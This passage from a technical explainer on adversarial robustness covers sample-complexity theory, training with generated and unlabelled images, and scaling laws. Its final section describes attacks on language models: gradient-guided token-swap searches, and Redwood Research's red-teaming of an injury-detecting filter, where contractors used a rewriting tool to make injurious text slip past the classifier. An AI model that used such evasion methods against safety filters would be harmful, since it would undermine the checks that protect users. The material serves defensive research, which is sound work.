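The proof of the lower limit gives the adversary the training examples and lets it cancel whatever they reveal. Suppose each coordinate of $\theta$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is

$$\mu=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\bar z,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the examples after multiplying each by its label. Given these examples, new inputs with label 1 follow a normal distribution around $\mu$. Those with label −1 follow one with the same spread around $-\mu$.

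The adversary subtracts $\mu$ from every input with label 1 and adds it to every input with label −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier built from the training examples is wrong half the time on average.

This attack is allowed only if no coordinate of $\mu$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. A typical coordinate has a size of about $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, and the largest of $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times as big. If $n$ is small compared with $\sigma^2$, the attack is therefore possible up to roughly

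$$n\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{2\ln d}.$$

Since $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, this gives the rate in the theorem. The logarithm comes from the single largest coordinate.

The adversary applies the same shift to every input in a class and doesn't need to know the classifier. The same changes therefore work on many inputs and against many models, as researchers have also observed with real networks.

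### A growth rate, not a number of pictures

An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so $\sqrt d$ is seven times as large. The upper limit on the number of examples grows by a factor of seven and the lower limit by a factor of about 4.7. (The increase from 5 to 14 examples is smaller because the formula becomes accurate only in much higher dimensions.)

These limits are no guide to how many pictures to collect. With the constants in Schmidt and colleagues' appendix, the theorem rules out success only when $n\le\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\ln d)$. In the case with $\varepsilon=0.25$, that threshold is 0.02 examples at CIFAR-10 size and 0.11 at ImageNet size. It reaches one example only when inputs have about 26 million values. The upper limit is $64\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, or 222 examples at CIFAR-10 size, but they prove it only for much weaker noise.

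The theorem shows that a shortage of data can cause a robust generalization gap by itself, but it doesn't show that this is what happens on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 pictures instead of five examples.

The number of extra examples robust learning needs also depends on how much the classes overlap. If $\sigma$ falls from 4.83 to 2.9 in the CIFAR-sized case, training on a single example gives a robust error below 1%. For classes this well separated, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues accept that real images may have less noise than their model, and that an algorithm with built-in information about $\theta$ could also do better.

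One of the paper's reviewers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) also pointed out that one example is enough for ordinary learning only because the two classes are mirror images, so an example of one class also shows where the other is. The reviewers still considered the lower limit valuable because it holds for any algorithm, even in such a simple task.

### Nearly black-and-white data

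A second artificial task shows that the gap can disappear for a different reason. Each input coordinate is 1 or −1, like a white or black pixel. The two classes have opposite templates, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's template with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, a match rate of about 60% is enough to reach a clean error of 1% from one example.

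Linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the coordinates as in the first task, again need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples to learn robustly, up to a logarithmic factor. A non-linear classifier can need fewer by first rounding every coordinate to 1 or −1. An adversary who changes each coordinate by less than 1 can't change its sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly, and one example is enough for robust learning too.

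This result led Schmidt and colleagues to replace the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. One of the layer's two channels outputs zero for every pixel value up to $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed per pixel, so it erases any allowed change to a black pixel. The network then needed far fewer training digits to become robust. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, it came close to the best published robustness even with ordinary training.

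The original network could have learned the same thresholds, and adversarially trained digit networks do, as earlier sections described. Building the thresholds in saves the examples needed to learn them. This works only if the designer knows something true about the data. On CIFAR-10, where most pixel values are between black and white, the thresholding layer made no significant difference.

Another reviewer doubted that the binary task fully explains why MNIST is easy, because the task treats pixels as independent once the class is fixed, whereas the pixels of a real digit form connected strokes.

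### Training on part of a data set

Schmidt and colleagues also measured how robust accuracy depends on the number of real training images. They drew random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, building each larger subset by adding images to the smaller one. On each subset they trained networks against PGD with several limits on the pixel changes, then tested every network against a 20-step attack. For each subset and attack strength, they reported the best network, so that a poor choice of training settings wouldn't look like a shortage of data.

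On all three data sets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more training images than reaching the same clean accuracy. SVHN gives the clearest evidence because it has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because the data set's 50,000 training pictures are too few to show where robust accuracy would level off. All the robust networks also came from PGD training, so the experiments measure how many pictures that method needs, and another method might need fewer.

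### Limits that hold for every distribution

The Gaussian task covers one family of distributions and allows any classifier. Learning theorists more often fix a class of classifiers, such as all those with flat boundaries, and ask how many examples are enough for any distribution. The answer depends on the VC dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For straight lines in a plane, $v$ is 3, because lines can split three points that aren't in a row in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen.

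If some classifier in the class makes no errors, ordinary learning reaches an error rate of $\eta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after a number of examples of order

$$\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta}.$$

Any classifier that fits all the training examples comes close to this rate. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that adversarial training, the equivalent approach to robust learning, can fail completely. They constructed a class with a VC dimension of only 1 for which it may never produce a robust classifier, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited examples.

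A small version of their construction shows why. Take 300 pictures, all with label 1, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Only 200 of them occur, but the learner doesn't know which. Every classifier in the class outputs 1 almost everywhere but has hidden errors near exactly 100 of the 300 pictures. One classifier has all its errors near the 100 pictures that never occur, so its robust error is zero. After 100 random examples, the learner has seen about 79 different pictures and can rule out every classifier with errors near those. It has no way to choose among the rest, and a random choice has a robust error of about 27%.

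More examples solve this small version, but for any given number of examples, there is a larger version that they don't solve. Montasser and colleagues combine versions of every size into one class, for which no number of examples is enough.

The failure occurs because the learner has to return a single classifier from the class. In the small version, no two classifiers share an error, so a majority vote among any three of them is right everywhere. An "improper" learner is allowed to return something outside the class, such as a vote. Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension, for any perturbation set, but the number of examples in their guarantee could grow exponentially with $v$.

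### How votes removed the exponential

Two papers from 2026 independently reduced the number of original examples needed for robust learning to the same order as in ordinary learning. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) draws many random samples from the training set, runs adversarial training on each and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) do the same with random subsets that include each example with probability one half.

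In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri consider how many training examples the vote would get wrong if each were left out in turn. If leaving out a picture makes the vote fail on some altered version of it, then at least half of the models trained without the picture misclassify that version. Every model trained with the picture classifies that version correctly, because the proof assumes a perfect fit. So if a model misclassifies the altered version, its training subset must have left out the original picture.

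There are exponentially many ways to leave pictures out, but a class with a small VC dimension $v$ can produce far fewer patterns of errors. If the vote failed on too many pictures, it would require more patterns than the class can produce. Comparing the two counts shows that the vote can fail on at most $60v$ pictures, whatever the perturbation set is. With $v=10$, that is 600 of 50,000 pictures, or 1.2%.

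This guarantee is empty for modern networks. Once $v$ is above 833, $60v$ is more than 50,000, and networks with millions of weights have far larger VC dimensions. The proof also assumes that some classifier in the class has no robust errors. Without this assumption, the number of examples grows with $1/\eta^2$ instead of $1/\eta$, as in ordinary learning.

Montasser's result is still surprising because the number of examples it requires doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation set. In an earlier guarantee, for an adversary with a list of $k$ allowed changes, that number grew in proportion to $\log k$, which is a factor of 6.7 for the 775 rotations and shifts in earlier sections.

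The 2026 guarantees limit how many examples robust learning needs in the worst case across all distributions. Robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning on a particular distribution, so the guarantees are compatible with the gap in the Gaussian task. Flat boundaries through the midpoint between the two centres have a VC dimension of $d$, so both kinds of learning need on the order of $d$ examples in the worst case. In the Gaussian task, ordinary learning needs only one example, and robust learning needs more than one but still far fewer than $d$.

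### What remains expensive

The number of training runs can still grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Montasser studies learners that can use a class only by running adversarial training on data sets of their choice. For some classes with VC dimension $v$, such a learner needs at least $2^{v+1}-1$ runs, which is 2,047 for $v=10$ and about 2.1 million for $v=20$. With fewer runs, its robust error is above 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many examples it has.

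These are specially constructed classes. For flat boundaries, a number of runs proportional to $v$ is enough, and for simple networks of on-off units, the number grows only as a power of $v$. The runs are independent, so they can all be done in parallel. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting in practice.

A weaker robustness goal can also reduce the number of examples needed. Robey counts a classifier as successful on an input if it is right on all but a small share of the allowed changes. Robey then constructs a class of classifiers for which meeting this goal takes no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This might be enough against random changes, but adversarial examples are often so rare among them that a classifier could meet the goal and still fail against a gradient search.

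### When more data lowers clean accuracy

Adding original examples can make an adversarially trained model less accurate on unaltered inputs. This happens when the perturbation set is so large that the adversary can reverse the useful features.

Consider inputs with 1,000 features, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus noise with standard deviation 1. The adversary may change each feature by 0.2, twice the size of the signal. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1, and training maximises the average score for the correct label under attack. It then gives a feature full weight if its average in the training data, after multiplying by the labels, is more than 0.2 from zero, and ignores the feature otherwise. The clean accuracy on new inputs is easy to calculate:

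| Training examples | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 200 | 81% |
| 500 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 52% |

With 50 examples, about a quarter of the features look stronger than 0.2 by chance. Training keeps these, and most have the right sign, so the classifier does well on unaltered inputs. With 1,000 examples, the averages are close to their true value of 0.1, and training discards almost every feature because the adversary could reverse it. It keeps fewer than one of the 1,000 features on average, so the classifier does little better than guessing.

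The classifier was not robust at any point in the table. More data only made it better at the min-max objective, and the best it can do against this adversary is ignore its input. If the adversary could change each feature by only 0.05, more data would help, and clean accuracy would rise to 99.9%.

The example depends on a linear classifier, a simple loss and an adversary strong enough to turn a typical input of one class into a typical input of the other. Pixel changes of 8/255 don't do that to photographs, so the example probably doesn't explain the gap on CIFAR-10. It is more relevant to large perturbations, such as changes of 0.4 per pixel on MNIST, which can turn one digit into another. With perturbations that large, collecting more digits could teach a network to ignore strokes that people rely on.

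## What more data has bought: unlabelled, generated and web-scale images

Robust learning may need more images than ordinary learning, but people don't have to label the extra ones. A network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images classifies about 96% of new images correctly, so it can label more images for adversarial training to use alongside the original set. Researchers call these labels pseudo-labels.

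### Why a model's own labels are good enough

A network under attack can fail by misreading the unaltered picture, or by reading it correctly but changing its answer when the pixels change slightly. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that the second kind is far more common. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was right on 87% of unaltered pictures and 46% of attacked ones, so 13 points of its 54% error under attack came from misread pictures and 41 from unstable answers. Training can check whether an answer is stable without knowing the correct label.

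Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove that pseudo-labels are enough in the two-Gaussian task from the previous section. There the learner multiplies each example by its label, 1 or −1, and averages the results to estimate the class centre $\theta$. Suppose a share $q$ of the labels is right. Each right label adds $\theta$ to the total and each wrong one subtracts it, so the average is

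$$(2q-1)\,\theta+\text{noise}.$$

Wrong labels shorten the estimate but don't change its direction, and a linear classifier uses only the direction. More examples reduce the noise in the estimate. The proof works as long as at least about 58% of the labels are right ($2q-1 \geq 1/6$).

The guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones for the same robust error, but this factor doesn't depend on the input dimension. In the CIFAR-sized example, where robust learning took five examples, one labelled example is enough to produce pseudo-labels that are right 99% of the time, so the other four hardly need human labels.

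Irrelevant images do more harm than wrong labels. If only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled images is relevant to the task, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant images as it would if all of them were relevant. When half are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant images and therefore four times as many images in total.

### Half a million unlabelled photographs

Carmon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in three steps:

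1. Train an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled pictures.
2. Use it to label 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 originally came.
3. Run adversarial training on all 550,000 pictures.

The resulting network, which has 36 million weights, reached 89.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.5% robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255. The best comparable network trained without the extra photographs reached 84.9% and 55.4%. Ordinary training on the same 550,000 pictures gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the extra photographs improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

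Human labels for the extra images would have added little robustness. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, by training with and without those labels. With perturbations limited to 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with them pseudo-labelled and 86.4% with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, training on 8,000 labelled images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones gave a more robust network than training on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

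Uesato and colleagues got similar results. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled pictures raised it to 54.1%, and giving those pictures their true labels raised it only to 55.5%. In another test, they replaced up to half of the labels with wrong ones, and robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

The two groups got different results from large sets of web photographs, though. Uesato and colleagues also drew on 80 Million Tiny Images and used a stronger attack for testing:

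| Added photographs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 49.0% |

Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop at 500,000 photographs to those that show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues may have avoided this drop because they trained their filter to recognise an eleventh class, "none of these". Uesato and colleagues instead kept photographs whose search terms matched a class, then ranked them by the confidence of a network trained on only the ten classes, which can assign high confidence to a picture of something else.

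With 200,000 of the photographs, making the network about three times as deep also raised robust accuracy from 53.4% to 56.3%.

### Pictures from a generator

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Researchers turned to image generators, which can produce any number of new pictures after training on CIFAR-10 alone. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used a diffusion model called DDPM to generate pictures and an ordinary classifier to label them.

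Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, which generates pictures of a requested class and so needs no separate labelling step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, combined pictures from three generators. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel:

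| Year | Generated pictures | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 267 million | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 267 million | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| 2021 | 1 million, with parts of pictures swapped | 267 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 267 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

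The 2024 network also trained on real CIFAR-10 pictures, one for every seven generated ones, and used some generated pictures twice, for a total of about 500 million.

EDM learned from the same 50,000 training images as the networks trained without generated data, so the rise in robust accuracy from 57% to 71% needed no new original examples. CIFAR-10's training set evidently contains enough information for a robust accuracy of at least 70%, but earlier methods failed to extract it. EDM presumably helps by interpolating well between the original images, since its design suits natural images.

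Even crude generated pictures helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew a million pictures from it. The pictures are extremely blurry, but mixing them in at a rate of one for every four originals raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Gowal and colleagues list three conditions that are enough for generated data to work, given an unlimited network and unlimited computation:

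- The classifier that supplies the labels is accurate on realistic pictures.
- The generator almost never produces pictures that are adversarial examples for that classifier.
- Every kind of realistic picture has some chance of appearing.

In practice, training doesn't have to meet the first condition exactly. The 267-million-weight network still reached 59.83% with labels from a classifier that was 74% accurate, compared with 63.58% when the classifier was 96% accurate.

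New original images can still help a lot. On Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40% using a generator trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone. A generator trained on all of ImageNet, which contains many more photographs, raised it to 31.30%. On ImageNet itself, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points from generated images, with perturbations limited to 4/255.

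### The gain from ten times as many pictures

To see what the number of pictures does by itself, everything else has to stay the same. Wang and colleagues ran this test with a 36-million-weight network. The first three rows below come from it, and the others come from comparisons in which training also became longer:

| Increase in generated pictures | Robust accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
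|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million, same training | 58.85% to 63.35% | 4.5 points |
| 1 million to 10 million, same training | 63.35% to 64.19% | 0.8 points |
| 5 million to 50 million, same training | 64.05% to 64.53% | 0.5 points |
| 1 million to 100 million, five times the training (2021) | 63.58% to 66.10% | 1.3 points |
| 5 million to 50 million, 2.5 times the training (2023) | 67.92% to 70.69% | 2.8 points |
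| 50 million to 300 million, five times the training and a larger network (2024) | 70.69% to 73.71% | 3.9 points |

With training length held fixed, the gain from adding generated images shrinks quickly, partly because most of a large set goes unused. The network trained for 400 epochs of 50,000 images, 70% of them generated, so it processed only 14 million generated images. A set of 50 million is therefore little better than a set of 20 million. When Wang and colleagues kept the set at 20 million and trained six times as long, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.3%.

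In published results so far, robustness gains have not clearly shrunk as data, training time and network size grew together. These comparisons also include better generators and other improvements, so the extra images account for only part of the gains.

Generated images also removed robust overfitting, which made longer training possible. The network's robust accuracy ended training 9 points below its peak without generated images, but this gap disappeared with 500,000 or more of them.

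### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues separated these influences by fitting a formula to the results of many training runs. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. In one version of their formula, the loss under attack is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. The last term, $E$, remains however large both become.

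$B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated pictures, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real pictures. A lower FID means a closer match. EDM's best setting has an FID of 1.82, and the best generator in the study has 1.65.

Robust accuracy falls almost linearly as $L$ rises, so the formula also predicts accuracy. For pictures from the best generator and a network of fixed size, it predicts these gains:

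| Increase in training pictures | Predicted gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 million to 100 million | 5.7 points |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3.4 points |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 2.0 points |

Each gain is about 59% of the one before. With unlimited images from that generator and a network of unlimited size, robust accuracy would level off at about 84%, or at about 90% if the generated images were perfect (an FID of zero).

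The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, between the network and the data. Because the exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are nearly equal, the two should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, it is best to use about 3.0 times as many weights and 3.3 times as many pictures. Adding poor pictures helps less, so the network should then grow faster than the data. For the worst generator setting, with an FID of 35.5, a related fit gives 5.4 times as many weights and only 1.9 times as many pictures.

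By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. Defenders who want a network that takes less computation to run can shrink it further, because halving the best size adds only about 10% to the training computation.

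The 73.71% network is a rough test of the formula outside the range of the fit, because the network was larger and saw more images than any used to fit this version. The formula predicts about 73.7%, but that is for a weaker attack, which usually gives accuracies about a point higher, so the agreement is slightly less exact than it looks.

Improving robustness much further by scaling alone would be impractical. The best network took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$, even with perfect generated images. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Each training step includes a ten-step search for adversarial examples, so it takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

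These forecasts hold only for the training method used in the fit. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a method in which the classifier trains on a diffusion model's images and also learns to match the model's internal representations of images. This consistently improved adversarial training across several data sets, so the same images can yield more robustness than their number suggests.

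### Attacks that also fool people

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked pictures no longer show what their labels describe. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this using the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which attacks succeeded against their best network. Three people classified the attacked versions and later the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

People classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average, and did much better on the originals. If they also classified correctly every picture that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

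The researchers classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because too few of the four judges could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. In one example, a picture of a horse had come to look like a dog. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Earlier sections described pixel changes that turn one handwritten digit into another. Changes of 8/255 are far smaller, but they can still alter what a CIFAR-10 picture appears to show, because the pictures are tiny and blurry and an attack on a robust network has to alter features that people also use. The search for adversarial examples during training can also produce such pictures, and the network then learns from a wrong label.

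The human score closely matches the predicted ceiling of about 90%, but this is weak evidence that invalid pictures cause the ceiling. All three people were on the research team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than them. The ceiling is also an extrapolation far beyond any trained network.

### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Most adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already flips images at random and crops them after adding a border. Rice and colleagues found that also masking or blending images gave no gain over early stopping. But Rebuffi and colleagues found that some stronger augmentations do help if the final network uses a running average of the weights from training.

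Averaging several versions of a network works best when all of them are good. With flips and crops alone, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, which makes the average less robust. CutMix, the cut-and-paste augmentation, prevents this decline. The best single version was no more robust with CutMix than with crops, but the average was. Its robust accuracy rose from 54.44% to 57.50% for a 36-million-weight network and from 57.17% to 60.07% for a 267-million-weight one.

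Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, also helped, while MixUp added only 0.91 points. AutoAugment and RandAugment raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that most augmentation adds little because the altered copies stay too close to the originals. They took 10,000 pictures from each of several sources and found the most similar other picture for each, using a measure based on a network's internal values. Ideally, a new picture should be as likely to resemble a test picture as a training picture:

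| Source | Closest to a training picture | Closest to a test picture | Closest to another picture from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 95.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Cutout | 94.2% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Diffusion model (DDPM) | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% |

Flipping or cropping a picture adds nothing new to it, so the result probably stays at least as close to the original as these altered copies do. Of the three augmentations, CutMix produces pictures furthest from the originals and also gave the largest gain in robust accuracy. The generated pictures and unlabelled photographs resembled training pictures about as often as test pictures.

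Augmentation helps little once a network has enough generated images. With a million DDPM images, CutMix raised the large network's robust accuracy by 0.6 points and did not help the small one. With a million EDM images, Wang and colleagues tried five kinds of augmentation on top of flips and crops, and none beat the 63.35% from flips and crops alone. AutoAugment and CutMix lowered it by about half a point.

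### Fewer, better pictures

Better generated images can greatly reduce the number needed. Gowal and colleagues trained a 36-million-parameter network with 100 million DDPM images and reached 63.38% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% with the same network design, 1 million EDM images and a fifth of the training epochs. They selected those images from 5 million by keeping the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest, so both the generator and the selection may have contributed.

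Image quality has a large effect by itself. Wang and colleagues ran EDM with fewer steps to produce worse images. A million of these images, with an FID of 35.5, gave a robust accuracy of 57.78%, lower than the 58.85% from 100,000 good ones.

Generated pictures need variety as well as realism. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, another generator, StyleGAN2, had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15), but training on its pictures gave lower robust accuracy (58.17% against 60.73%). StyleGAN2's pictures resembled one another slightly more often and covered slightly fewer of the test pictures. Keeping only the most realistic or most confidently classified pictures could therefore discard useful variety.

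### Ordinary training on billions of pictures

Many recent vision models learn from far more pictures than these but without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 such models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways:

- random changes of colour, contrast and brightness
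- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture
- object manipulations
- common corruptions such as blur and fog
- changes of artistic style

The results are attack success rates, meaning the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the attack changes them. None of the attacks uses the model's gradients, so the results concern visible changes, and we can't tell from them whether web-scale training protects against small pixel changes found by search.

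On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training pictures, or about 13 points over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and model size together, a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, or about 2 points over the whole range, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 12.5 points. These estimates are rough because they come from only 36 models, which also differ in design and training method.

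The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and attacks succeeded on 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly. Two SigLIP models of similar size were almost as robust after training on 155 times as many images from the web. CLIP models mostly did worse than the amount of their data would suggest, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality of their web images is the reason. But among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more images were almost always more robust.

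Targeted training can help more than scale with a particular failure. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50, one of the older and weaker models, with geometric masks on half of the pictures. It came close to human accuracy on such masks and generalised to new mask shapes, sizes and angles, but not to new colours. People classified over 93% of pictures correctly even under the heaviest masks, while the best models classified about 87% correctly.

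Adversarial training on such collections would take a very large amount of computation. If it takes nine times as much as ordinary training, one pass over 22 billion pictures would require as much computation as ordinary training on about 200 billion. A defender would also have to decide how much of that computation to use for a larger network, and in the CIFAR-10 scaling law the best split between weights and pictures is close to even.

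## Data-side defences for language models

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes a continuation. An attacker can only swap one token for another, not change it slightly like the brightness of a pixel, so they can't follow the slopes of the loss in small steps. Search programs instead use the slopes to estimate which swaps are most harmful, try those and keep the best. Random sampling is unlikely to do as well, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token additions to a text.

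Text also has no simple distance measure that reflects differences in meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one token, while translation keeps the meaning but changes nearly every token. Researchers therefore define the perturbation set by the kind of change allowed, such as "any ten tokens at the end", or allow any text.

Language models also fail differently from image classifiers, usually by writing something harmful or false rather than by picking the wrong class. A person or another model has to judge the reply. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply the first time may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of failure, and there is no sharp boundary between prompts that cause failures and prompts that don't.

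### The three defences in text form

- **Adversarial training** uses prompts that people or search programs have found to make the current model fail.
- **Semantic augmentation** uses paraphrased, misspelled, translated or reformatted prompts.
- **Random noise** has two forms. A training program can insert random tokens, or it can add small random values to the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model.

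There is little evidence on random noise. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers on texts with ten random tokens added at the end. They drew new tokens until the model misclassified the text or the budget ran out, which is closer to worst-of-k training than to plain noise. This training reduced the success rate of a gradient-guided attack on small models from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models improved less.

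A defender can make changes to a language model's internal numbers as small as they like, and a program can use gradients to search for these changes, as it would for changes to pixels. Howe and colleagues point out that this search takes less computation than swapping tokens. However, the altered numbers may not correspond to any text a user could type.

### The high-stakes reliability experiment

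Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to train rare failures out of a language system. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) took three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and had a model write a fourth. They trained a second model, a classifier with 304 million weights, to reject any new sentence in which someone was injured. They aimed for no detectable failures.

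A filter like this adds a second model, so the whole system isn't a data-side defence. But training the filter raises the same question of how much data it takes to remove rare failures.

The researchers began with labelled story snippets and added adversarial examples in three rounds. Contractors first wrote snippets describing injuries that the classifier missed. Then GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also missed. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

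| Source | Labelled training snippets | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Only about 6,400 of the 18,910 snippets from the three rounds contained an injury and so were real failures. Augmenting text is harder than rotating a picture. A picture of a cat keeps its label when rotated slightly, but most of the paraphrases that passed the classifier described no injury, so people had to label them all.

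Ziegler and colleagues set the filter to reject anything it scored above roughly 0.2% likely to be injurious. Human raters liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. They then compared a classifier trained only on stories with one trained on all three rounds as well, keeping the total number of training snippets the same:

| Test | Stories only | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
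| Injuries missed in random snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered sentences | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure without the tool | 20 | 44 |

The strict threshold accounted for most of the reduction in failures on random text. About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences contained an injury, so even the first classifier cut the rate roughly 800-fold. The difference between 3.0 and 2.2 failures per 100,000 is not meaningful, because each estimate rests on two missed injuries. The researchers had 100,033 labelled sentences. If they tested the two classifiers on separate samples, they would have needed about 1.6 million for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate from 3 in 100,000.

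The adversarial tests showed a modest improvement. The final classifier also caught most of the rewrites aimed at earlier versions. Rewrites aimed at the final classifier fooled the earlier versions too, so its remaining failures were mostly old ones that training hadn't fixed.

In a follow-up, Redwood Research called its first announcement too positive. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher produced a sentence plainly describing a character's violent death, which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Redwood suggested several reasons for the weak result. Contractors had mostly written borderline injuries, so the training data contained few blatant ones. The researchers updated the model only once while collecting rewrites with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to spot the style of the rewrites instead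 of the injuries.

Programs can supply new attacks on images at every training step, but people are too slow to do the same. Redwood Research didn't regard the project as proof that the approach fails, since a larger model and better-run data collection might have improved the results.

### How model size and computation change the balance

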